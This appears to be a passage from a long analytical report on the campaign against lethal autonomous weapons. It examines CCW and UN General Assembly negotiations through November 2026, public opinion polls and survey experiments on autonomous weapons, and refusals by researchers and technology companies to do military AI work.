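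The review conference of December 2021 was the first real test of whether the parties would go beyond their 2019 principles. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia, the United States and others resisted. The parties only reaffirmed the principles and sent the subject back to the experts. Switzerland, speaking for Germany too, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both complained about obstruction rather than the weapons. Switzerland regretted that some countries were misusing the consensus rule, and the Campaign accused a minority of holding "the majority of states hostage".

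The CCW Group of Governmental Experts then met for ten days in March and July 2022, according to its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Stop Killer Robots complained that the report contained no prohibitions, regulations or commitment to negotiate, although most states had called for a binding instrument.

The 2023 report had more substance and outlined the two-tier approach. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it concluded that states should limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration and scope of its operations, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

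In October 2023 Secretary-General Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, asked governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). In November the CCW parties gave the experts a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the parties had committed themselves to working until the Secretary-General's deadline without negotiating the treaty he had asked for.

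The GGE on LAWS still made more progress under this mandate than before, partly because of how its chair ran it. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024. He drafted it from the states' own proposals and revised it as the discussion went on, so delegates had to argue about particular words instead of restating their positions as they had earlier. The text stayed provisional because the group worked on the understanding that no part of it had consensus until the whole did.

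Some delegates even objected to the word "lethal", arguing that death is an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of the weapon, since an autonomous weapon can also injure people or wreck equipment. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair's solution in September 2025 was to keep the word and add that using a weapon without killing anyone doesn't exclude it from the definition.

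### The votes in New York

In 2023, Austria and other supporters of a treaty took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Delegates vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and again in the plenary, usually in December.

The General Assembly's requests have grown stronger. According to the UN meeting record, the 2023 resolution stressed the problem's urgency and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 the Assembly added talks in New York, the first open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 resolution asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous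 weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the resolution extremely disappointing because it neither called for immediate negotiations nor scheduled further talks outside the CCW. The plenary adopted it on 1 December 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations on rules, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

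In the table, a dash marks a number or a list of names that the published summaries leave out.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First Committee** | | | | |
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | – |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
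| **Plenary** | | | | |
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | – |

Small changes in the vote totals mean little because they depend on which countries were present. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the plenary to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded a yes vote only in the plenary. Support was about as broad in 2026 as at the start, a modest success given how much more the later text called for.

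The list of opponents changed more. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023, while Israel and North Korea abstained, but in October 2026 all three voted against. India was no longer among the opponents. The campaign kept its large majority but lost the United States, the one leading military power that had voted with it. The stronger wording may explain some of that, but if the campaign were successfully shaming governments, they should find it harder over time to vote no.

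A government that votes for these resolutions has not said that owning or using an autonomous weapon is disgraceful. The resolutions refer to "serious challenges and concerns" and the need for rules. The Assembly has used much harsher language about other weapons. In 1961 it declared that any state using nuclear weapons would be committing "a crime against mankind and civilization", over the opposition of the United States and its allies. A government that votes to regulate autonomous weapons may not even want binding rules. Britain, Japan and South Korea neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained, yet in November 2026 two EU diplomats listed all three among the countries resisting a binding instrument.

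Support also shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution. About 100 wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the November conference. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 that had said by September that they supported moving to negotiations. Seven put forward a proposal to start them. These counts come from different observers and measure slightly different things, and a state can agree with a proposal without sponsoring it. Still, many of the 163 seem to disapprove of unregulated autonomous weapons in a general way but would not put much diplomatic effort into regulating them. Most of them don't manufacture such weapons, so they also gave up very little by voting for the resolution.

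The 76 states are more informative than the 163, and their number has grown quickly, from 42 in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 in August 2026, including 66 CCW parties. In September, the number of CCW parties reached 70, a record and a majority of the 128, but the consensus rule still allows a single party to block a decision.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

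The GGE adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch summarised the report for the committee preparing the review conference, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that session. Its elements begin with the definition. They then affirm that international humanitarian law applies, set out related prohibitions and regulations, and require control and human judgment so that states comply with the law. The next elements are measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect. The last elements cover responsibility and accountability.

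The prohibitions are narrower than they sound. Human Rights Watch describes them as restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, but armies were already forbidden to use such systems. Before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate said in the UN transcript that Turkey understands the word "must" throughout the text to reflect obligations that states already have. On that reading, the elements outlaw nothing that was lawful before. They might still be useful, because states that agree on how the law applies to a machine can hold each other to it more easily.

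The duty of control is similarly flexible. Italy's delegate told the committee that humans can exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly, and Turkey recorded its understanding that nobody has to control a weapon constantly and directly in every phase of its use. A Harpy crew could plausibly claim to meet this standard. The American delegate praised these paragraphs as a critical advance, which is at least some evidence that they don't threaten what the United States wants to build.

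States also cut a good deal to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", and Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the text. By its account, the final version:

- no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons
- covers only international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law
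- drops the reference to ethical considerations
- drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The change from all international law to humanitarian law leaves out human rights law, which the campaign had come to rely on. Predictability and traceability would have helped investigators check whether somebody had really controlled an attack.

The August 2026 draft already lacked a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) asked states to include such a ban in any future treaty, but the chair's summary of the adopted text does not mention one. The experts also left several technical questions open. France's delegate listed legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on systems that change their own mission parameters.

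The deletion of the reference to ethics probably matters most for stigma. A text that mentions only legal compliance treats an autonomous weapon like a rifle, as something a state may own if it uses it properly. Some governments seem to have understood that stigma was at stake. India's delegate told the preparatory committee that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided". Russia's delegate went further and said that the weapons had big advantages and could make it easier to respect the law, which is not something a state under stigma would usually say.

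Even so, the talks did produce a loose shared standard of human control. Russia called human control important in the same speech, though it wanted each state to decide what form it should take. The campaign has changed what a government can respectably say, since even the main opponents of a treaty feel obliged to say they support human control. So far, the standard is a duty to maintain that control, vague enough for every army to claim that it complies, and the weapon itself has not become disreputable.

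### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to start negotiations on rules. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) relays accounts from Politico and NPR that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. France and Germany took positions in between. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether it would be legally binding.

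Delegations spent much of the last night on one verb. Thöni told reporters that some of them would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties settled on "elaborate". Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving with nothing. Thöni announced the deal at about half past four on Saturday morning.

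The new mandate gives the GGE two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. The group will meet in March and August 2027 and report in 2028. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something optional. The old mandate asked only for elements of an instrument, so the parties have moved closer to a treaty text. But they have put off deciding on the legal form, which divides them, and any recommendation will again need consensus.

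Reactions to the outcome differed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. According to A News, she told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk.

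Nakamitsu and the ICRC largely agree on the facts but compare the result with different things. Nakamitsu had just watched a week in which Russia might have blocked any mandate, and compared with that outcome, two more years of work on an instrument is a decent result. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year. The process has failed to meet the goal that Guterres and Spoljaric set in 2023, a treaty concluded by 2026, and nobody at the conference claimed otherwise. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse, which seems about right.

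### A treaty without the main producers

After the conference, some observers and former officers told states to prepare for a process outside the CCW, InfoCom reports. A willing government could host its own conference, as Canada did for landmines, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, but the Assembly adopted the same text by vote within a week. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, although every nuclear-armed state stayed away.

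In September, Panama's delegate mentioned a less familiar option, Article 8 of the CCW. It lets any party propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference on the proposal and invite all states. With 70 of 128 parties in favour of negotiations, supporters might have a narrow majority. They would still have to settle how the conference makes decisions, and the holdout states would insist on consensus there too.

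Even if the main producers stayed out, a treaty would bind its members, so they could not later buy the prohibited weapons when these became cheap and common. That has some value because most of the states that might use autonomous weapons in the coming decades don't have them yet. A treaty would also give campaigners the fixed line they have lacked. Banks and pension funds in member states would then have a legal reason to avoid companies that make the prohibited weapons.

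There is some evidence that this last kind of pressure can reach producers in countries that never signed. The United States did not join the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but the American company Textron stopped making its cluster weapon, the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, in 2016, citing weak orders and a political climate that made foreign sales difficult. However, the United States sent cluster munitions from its stockpile to Ukraine in 2023. The nuclear ban treaty is a worse precedent, since no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. For autonomous weapons, the outcome would probably depend on how useful armies found them and on whether the treaty's members included countries whose orders and alliances mattered to the producers.

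Even some states that want a treaty don't want to leave the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned in the same speech that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions and lose the military powers. When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, they said the review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported. Supporters of a separate treaty would need a group of governments willing to proceed without Washington and Moscow and to pay for years of meetings. In November, four of the seven states that had proposed negotiations made concessions within a week, when the alternative was no deal.

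## Did the public come to reject autonomous weapons?

In polls that describe autonomous weapons, most respondents say they oppose using them. Campaigners have relied on such answers from the start, partly because of the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and says that the "dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch invoked the clause in *Losing Humanity*.

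But people can oppose a weapon without holding a taboo against it. Someone who objects because she expects the machine to hit the wrong people may drop her objection if it proves accurate, while someone with a taboo refuses the weapon even after hearing that it works better than the alternative. Ordinary polls can't separate the two because respondents have to guess how well the weapon works. Testing for the second sign of stigma, condemnation that persists after people are told the weapon works, therefore requires experiments in which researchers vary what they tell people.

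### The campaign's polls

The polling company Ipsos has run the largest surveys, in three waves, at least two of them for the campaign. It told respondents that autonomous weapons, unlike drones, choose and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. In January 2017, 56% were opposed. In December 2018, across 26 countries, 61% were opposed and 22% were in favour (Ipsos, 2019). In the last wave, which surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries from November 2020 to January 2021, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% had no opinion (Ipsos, *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021).

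Opinion varied widely between countries. In 2018 opposition was highest in Turkey (78%), South Korea (74%) and Hungary (74%). Americans opposed the weapons by 52% to 24% and Chinese respondents by 60% to 32%, but Israelis were evenly split, 41% to 41%, and Indians were in favour by 50% to 37%. In the next wave, Stop Killer Robots could cite majorities against the weapons in Russia (58%), the United Kingdom (56%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%). The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong* noted that India was the only country with a majority in favour.

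Over two years, opposition rose by twelve points in Israel and fell by seven in China. No obvious event explains these swings, which suggests that many people were answering a question they had barely thought about. Ipsos also polls online, and its panels in India and China reach mainly urban, educated people.

Public opposition to autonomous weapons does not always determine government policy. About three quarters of the public in both Turkey and South Korea opposed the weapons, yet both governments have resisted a binding instrument.

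Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), 66% agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and only 42% were worried about technical failures. This is the most encouraging result in the series for the campaign, because if most opponents object to machines killing at all, improvements in the technology should not change their minds.

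People also supported a treaty. In a 2019 poll of ten European countries, almost three in four respondents wanted their government to work for a ban (Human Rights Watch, *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban*, 2019).

### Newer polls

More recent surveys are mostly American, and the answers depend a good deal on the question. Gallup found in 2025 that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for use in military conflicts and 39% favoured it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinions shifted when Gallup asked people to suppose that another country was developing such weapons. An earlier survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found the same shift on AI for warfare in general.

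Respondents are much firmer when asked who should decide. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults in March 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. When asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no, most of them strongly, and 29% said yes. So at least some of those who endorsed human judgment would allow AI weapons to kill without it in some cases.

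A month earlier, Morning Consult had polled 1,976 adults for ITIF (2026), a think tank that is generally friendly to new technology. In that poll, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But 75% also said that AI was not *yet* reliable enough for life-and-death decisions without oversight, so the poll doesn't show what they would think of a reliable system. Nearly half (49%) supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and another 21% supported deploying them. Most people view nerve gas much more harshly, and a government would not normally admit to researching new kinds of it.

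The best recent international evidence comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, who surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. They described six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention", and asked how appropriate each was on a scale from 1 to 7. The fully autonomous system was the least popular in all nine countries. However, only in Britain did its average score (3.89) fall below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

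The question described a system that sounds like air defence, so people who do not think of themselves as supporters of killer robots may well have approved of it. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections to lethal autonomy would have shaped the answers more strongly if the question had described an offensive weapon. Even so, the average person in most of these countries did not regard autonomous killing as unacceptable.

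Jungherr and colleagues also found that believing AI is good for society was by far the best predictor of approval, followed by a hawkish outlook on foreign policy. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system, but their average view of all six uses was almost the same as other people's. Surprisingly, people who saw greater dangers in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some of these people may consider AI powerful and so want their own army to have it, though a single survey can't confirm this. If so, making people afraid of a technology will not necessarily make them want their country to give it up.

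### What happens when the weapon works better

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who later defended the campaign's strategy in Geneva, ran the first substantial survey in 2013. About 55% of her 1,000 American respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) she reported that soldiers, veterans and their families were more opposed than other people, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. When respondents explained their views in their own words, supporters mostly wanted to protect American forces, and hardly any mentioned sparing foreign civilians. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, and some feared that machines would run out of control.

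Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, then tested how firm this opposition was. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked one group for their views without giving any context and found 48% against and 38% in favour, close to Carpenter's result, although Horowitz used a convenience sample. Support was higher in groups that read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that public opposition was "contextual". In *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report on one of his talks, the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology. The report is weak evidence for this claim, but the Gallup and Brookings polls point in the same direction.

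Kevin Young and Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films just before asking their opinion made a difference only among the heavy viewers. Since people choose their own films, the correlation doesn't prove that *The Terminator* made anyone oppose the weapons, but it gives little support to the fear that mentioning the film would discredit the cause with the public.

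The experiment that bears most directly on the second sign is by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Its commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose human pilot picks the target or a drone whose program picks it. Respondents said which one he should use. The researchers varied what people read about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents:

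- With no information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone.
- When both drones carried the same risk, the odds of choosing it doubled.
- When the piloted drone carried a slightly higher risk, the odds rose a further tenfold.
- When the piloted drone carried a much higher risk, there was no further significant change.

If we work back from the 7% and ignore the statistical controls, these odds correspond to very roughly 13%, 60% and 65% choosing the machine. So almost everyone seemed averse to the machine, but about half the sample dropped that aversion once they read that the machine would make somewhat fewer mistakes.

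A separate survey of 300 people helps explain the low starting point. Respondents guessed that the risk of hitting the wrong target was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Many of the 93% who rejected the autonomous drone had apparently assumed that it was less accurate. But this assumption doesn't fully explain the rejection, because respondents who guessed that the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

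Rosendorf and colleagues also tested two of the campaign's other arguments. Telling some respondents that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference to their choice. To test the dignity argument, the researchers surveyed 836 of the same people a month later and measured how much they cared about human dignity, partly by asking about a machine that carries out executions. People who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this preference, too, mostly disappeared when the autonomous drone was the more accurate option. In another survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one, although 41% thought the autonomous killing less ethical.

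This is awkward for the campaign, which had moved towards the dignity argument. Many people do think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, as did the Ipsos respondents who ticked "moral line". But they don't seem to see it as an indignity to the victim, and few mentioned dignity when they explained their choice in their own words. Better engineering can't defeat the dignity argument, but the argument is less useful to the campaign if most people don't share it.

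The result does not seem to be limited to Americans or to terrorist targets. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann have since run a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall.

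### Would nuclear or chemical weapons pass the same test?

The American public's nuclear taboo doesn't clearly meet this standard, and it would be unfair to hold autonomous weapons to a standard that no weapon meets. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a weapons laboratory in Syria. In one version, discussed on the blog Duck of Minerva, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even then, 39% preferred the nuclear strike and 52% would have approved of it. Chemical weapons come somewhat closer to meeting the standard. A comparison by Smetana and others found that people were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, although another study concluded that many who profess the chemical taboo are insincere.

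*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reviews both findings and then compares several weapons in one experiment. It showed 1,046 Americans pairs of military strikes that differed at random in the weapon used, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but the kind of weapon mattered even when the deaths and the chance of success were the same. People preferred cyberattacks, then conventional weapons, then cluster munitions, and ranked chemical, biological and nuclear weapons last. They often turned down a more effective or less deadly strike because it used a weapon they disliked. The older taboos are real in the sense that they count against a weapon whatever else people know about it, though they don't decide every case.

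Nobody has put autonomous weapons into that ranking, which would be the obvious next experiment. In the Rosendorf study, respondents were still averse to the autonomous drone when both drones were equally risky, which suggests that autonomous weapons would rank below piloted drones. It seems doubtful that they would rank anywhere near poison gas, though this is a guess, since a slight advantage in accuracy was enough to make a majority choose them.

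The nuclear test required people who chose the strike in Syria to accept thousands of additional civilian deaths for the sake of success, whereas people could choose the autonomous drone in Nigeria simply because they preferred fewer civilian deaths. Someone who chooses the drone for that reason is still acting on a moral concern. This makes autonomous weapons harder to stigmatize than nuclear ones, because their makers can claim to serve the same value as their critics.

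### Do accuracy claims rig the test?

Carpenter objected strongly to Horowitz's experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She argued that you can get people to say almost anything you want if you tell them a weapon is necessary and effective. Horowitz had given people reasons to favour the weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. She also thought he was measuring what people will tolerate when an expert assures them it's useful, whereas the public conscience is what they think is right. She compared such questions to scenarios in which torture is certain to stop a bomb. Those scenarios persuade some people, but a majority of Americans still opposed torture throughout the Bush years.

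Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that he had told some respondents the weapons were not more effective, and that he had focused on favourable claims because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons without hearing such claims. He argued that people know little about the subject and that, in real politics, they will hear about it from officials and campaigners who want to persuade them. He had not claimed to measure the public conscience.

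Carpenter was right about the omission of civilian deaths, but the Rosendorf experiment partly corrected this. It focused on civilians throughout and gave people a humanitarian reason to choose either drone, yet opinion still moved a great deal. Her objection still has some force because respondents in an experiment receive the error rates as facts, whereas citizens would hear them from an army or a manufacturer while critics disputed them. The experiments therefore probably show the most that accuracy claims could shift opinion. Respondents also had to choose which drone to send and could not call off the strike, so someone who picked the autonomous drone might still vote for a treaty to ban it.

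Some of the public still opposes autonomous weapons on principle. By the same rough arithmetic, about a third of the Rosendorf sample still wanted a human pilot after reading that he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake, although some may not have believed the figures. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) also found that moral conviction was common in two American surveys, alongside attitudes that depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A committed minority of that size could sustain a campaign for decades. But stigma depends on people expecting disapproval from nearly everyone around them, and on this evidence a government that could credibly claim to make fewer mistakes could expect approval from about half the public.

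### Has opinion changed since 2013?

The only international series is the one by Ipsos, and it stopped in January 2021, before the drone war in Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT. Opposition rose by five points between the first and second waves, but the countries differed (Israel was missing from the first), and it then stood still. American figures cover a longer period, although the questions differ too much to form a series:

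| Survey of Americans | Question | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Feelings about the weapons | 55% | – |
| Horowitz, published 2016 | Similar, with no context | 48% | 38% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Use in war | 52% | 24% |
| Ipsos, 2020–21 | Use in war | 55% | – |
| Gallup, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 48% | 39% |
| ARI, 2026 | AI ever deciding alone to kill | 57% | 29% |

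About half of Americans objected to autonomous weapons in 2013, and about half object now. *Adopting AI* (2023) made a rare like-for-like comparison of representative American samples from 2018 and 2020, and found that opposition to military uses of AI had grown slightly. These results don't suggest that the public adopted the campaign's view over thirteen years. Most of the opposition already existed in the year the campaign began, so the campaign can hardly have created it. The campaign may have kept opinion from softening as the technology became familiar, but we can't learn from surveys what people would have thought without it.

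In the 2017 wave, 29% of respondents under 35 supported autonomous weapons, compared with 18% of those aged 50 to 64, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. Among Americans, the figures were 41% and 28%. If people keep these views as they age, opposition will slowly decline, but nobody has followed the same generation for long enough to know whether they do.

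### Votes and parliaments

Parliaments have occasionally taken up the issue. In 2018 the European Parliament called for negotiations on a ban, Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in favour of one, and Germany's governing parties promised in their coalition agreement to seek to outlaw autonomous weapons worldwide. Belgium later co-sponsored the proposal for negotiations in Geneva, but Germany did not, and no German government appears to have lost support among voters as a result. There is no sign that the issue has decided an election anywhere. Horowitz remarked in 2016 that it was not a hot-button issue for Americans, and politicians have little reason to fear voters over a preference those voters hold weakly.

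In January 2026 the US Defense Department issued an AI memo that apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise human judgment over autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Within two months, the ITIF and ARI polls found that three quarters or more of Americans favoured human judgment. The subject made headlines that spring because of a contract dispute, in which the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters in March, nearly half sided with the company against the defence secretary. Their answers mix views on weapons with views on surveillance, the company and the administration, so the survey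 is a poor measure of how many people would change their vote over killer robots.

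## Did the refusals of researchers and companies hold?

Unlike most voters, engineers and their employers sometimes have to act on their views about autonomous weapons, because somebody has to write the software. The third sign of stigma is that such people refuse the work even when they lose something by refusing. Since 2015 they have signed letters and pledges, threatened a boycott, resigned, and turned down contracts. Most of these acts required little sacrifice. The largest AI companies have since loosened their rules against military work, though one of them gave up a great deal of business in 2026 to keep a limit on autonomous weapons.

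### Letters, a pledge and a boycott

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later made *Slaughterbots*, published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and asked for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. They wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological ones, and do not want others to tarnish their field by doing so.

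The signatories feared that the weapons would discredit everyone who worked on AI, which is close to what Goffman meant by stigma. But in the letter they only asked governments to act and made no commitments themselves, so anyone who signed it could still accept a defence grant.

The institute's pledge of July 2018 went further, committing its signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 people and more than 160 organisations had signed by the launch, among them Google DeepMind, its three founders, and Musk. A promise about one's own conduct is more informative than an appeal to governments, because the person making it can break it. But nobody checked whether the signatories kept theirs, and most of them worked at universities and companies that had no weapons contracts to give up.

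It was also hard to tell what would break the pledge, and no one had the job of deciding. Musk's AI company, xAI, accepted a Pentagon contract in 2025, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that xAI and SpaceX were competing in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled software for swarms of autonomous drones. That looks like a breach, but Musk could deny it because a swarm can fly itself without choosing whom to kill.

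The threatened boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, had a more definite result. In February 2018 KAIST opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April more than fifty researchers from about thirty countries, organised by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. He promised this almost at once, and Walsh called off the boycott within a week.

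A respected group threatened KAIST with disgrace, and the university cared enough about its standing to respond, which is how stigma is supposed to work. However, KAIST kept the centre and its partner, and its president said it had never intended to build such weapons, so the researchers may have obtained a promise not to do something nobody was planning. A university also depends on foreign colleagues in a way that an arms company does not. Hanwha sells to defence ministries, so Walsh's group had nothing to withhold from it.

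### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage. In spring 2018 some 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out several applications, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. He added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

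Google paid something for this. Maven was a small contract, but internal emails that journalists obtained suggested that executives had hoped for as much as $250 million a year from it. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. (It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may have made a virtue of necessity.)

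Maven, though, is weak evidence of a stigma against autonomous weapons. It was a decision-support system whose output went to human analysts, and the employees objected to war work in general.

The Pentagon still got its system. Other contractors, chiefly the data company Palantir, took over the work, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Some of Google's rivals publicly criticised the refusal. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in October 2018 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

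The best measure of researchers' opinions is a survey from about a year later, in autumn 2019, which Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It covered 524 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Military surveillance fell in between. So researchers distinguished the weapons from other military uses, as we would expect if the weapons carried a specific stigma. But only about 17% of those invited took part, and people who feel strongly about AI ethics may have been more likely to answer. The survey is also seven years old and predates ChatGPT and the full-scale war in Ukraine. The field has grown enormously since, so we can't infer from the survey what researchers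 think now.

### How the companies changed their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". The company then removed those words but kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, citing cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms company, to improve defences against drones. By June 2025 it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

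Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

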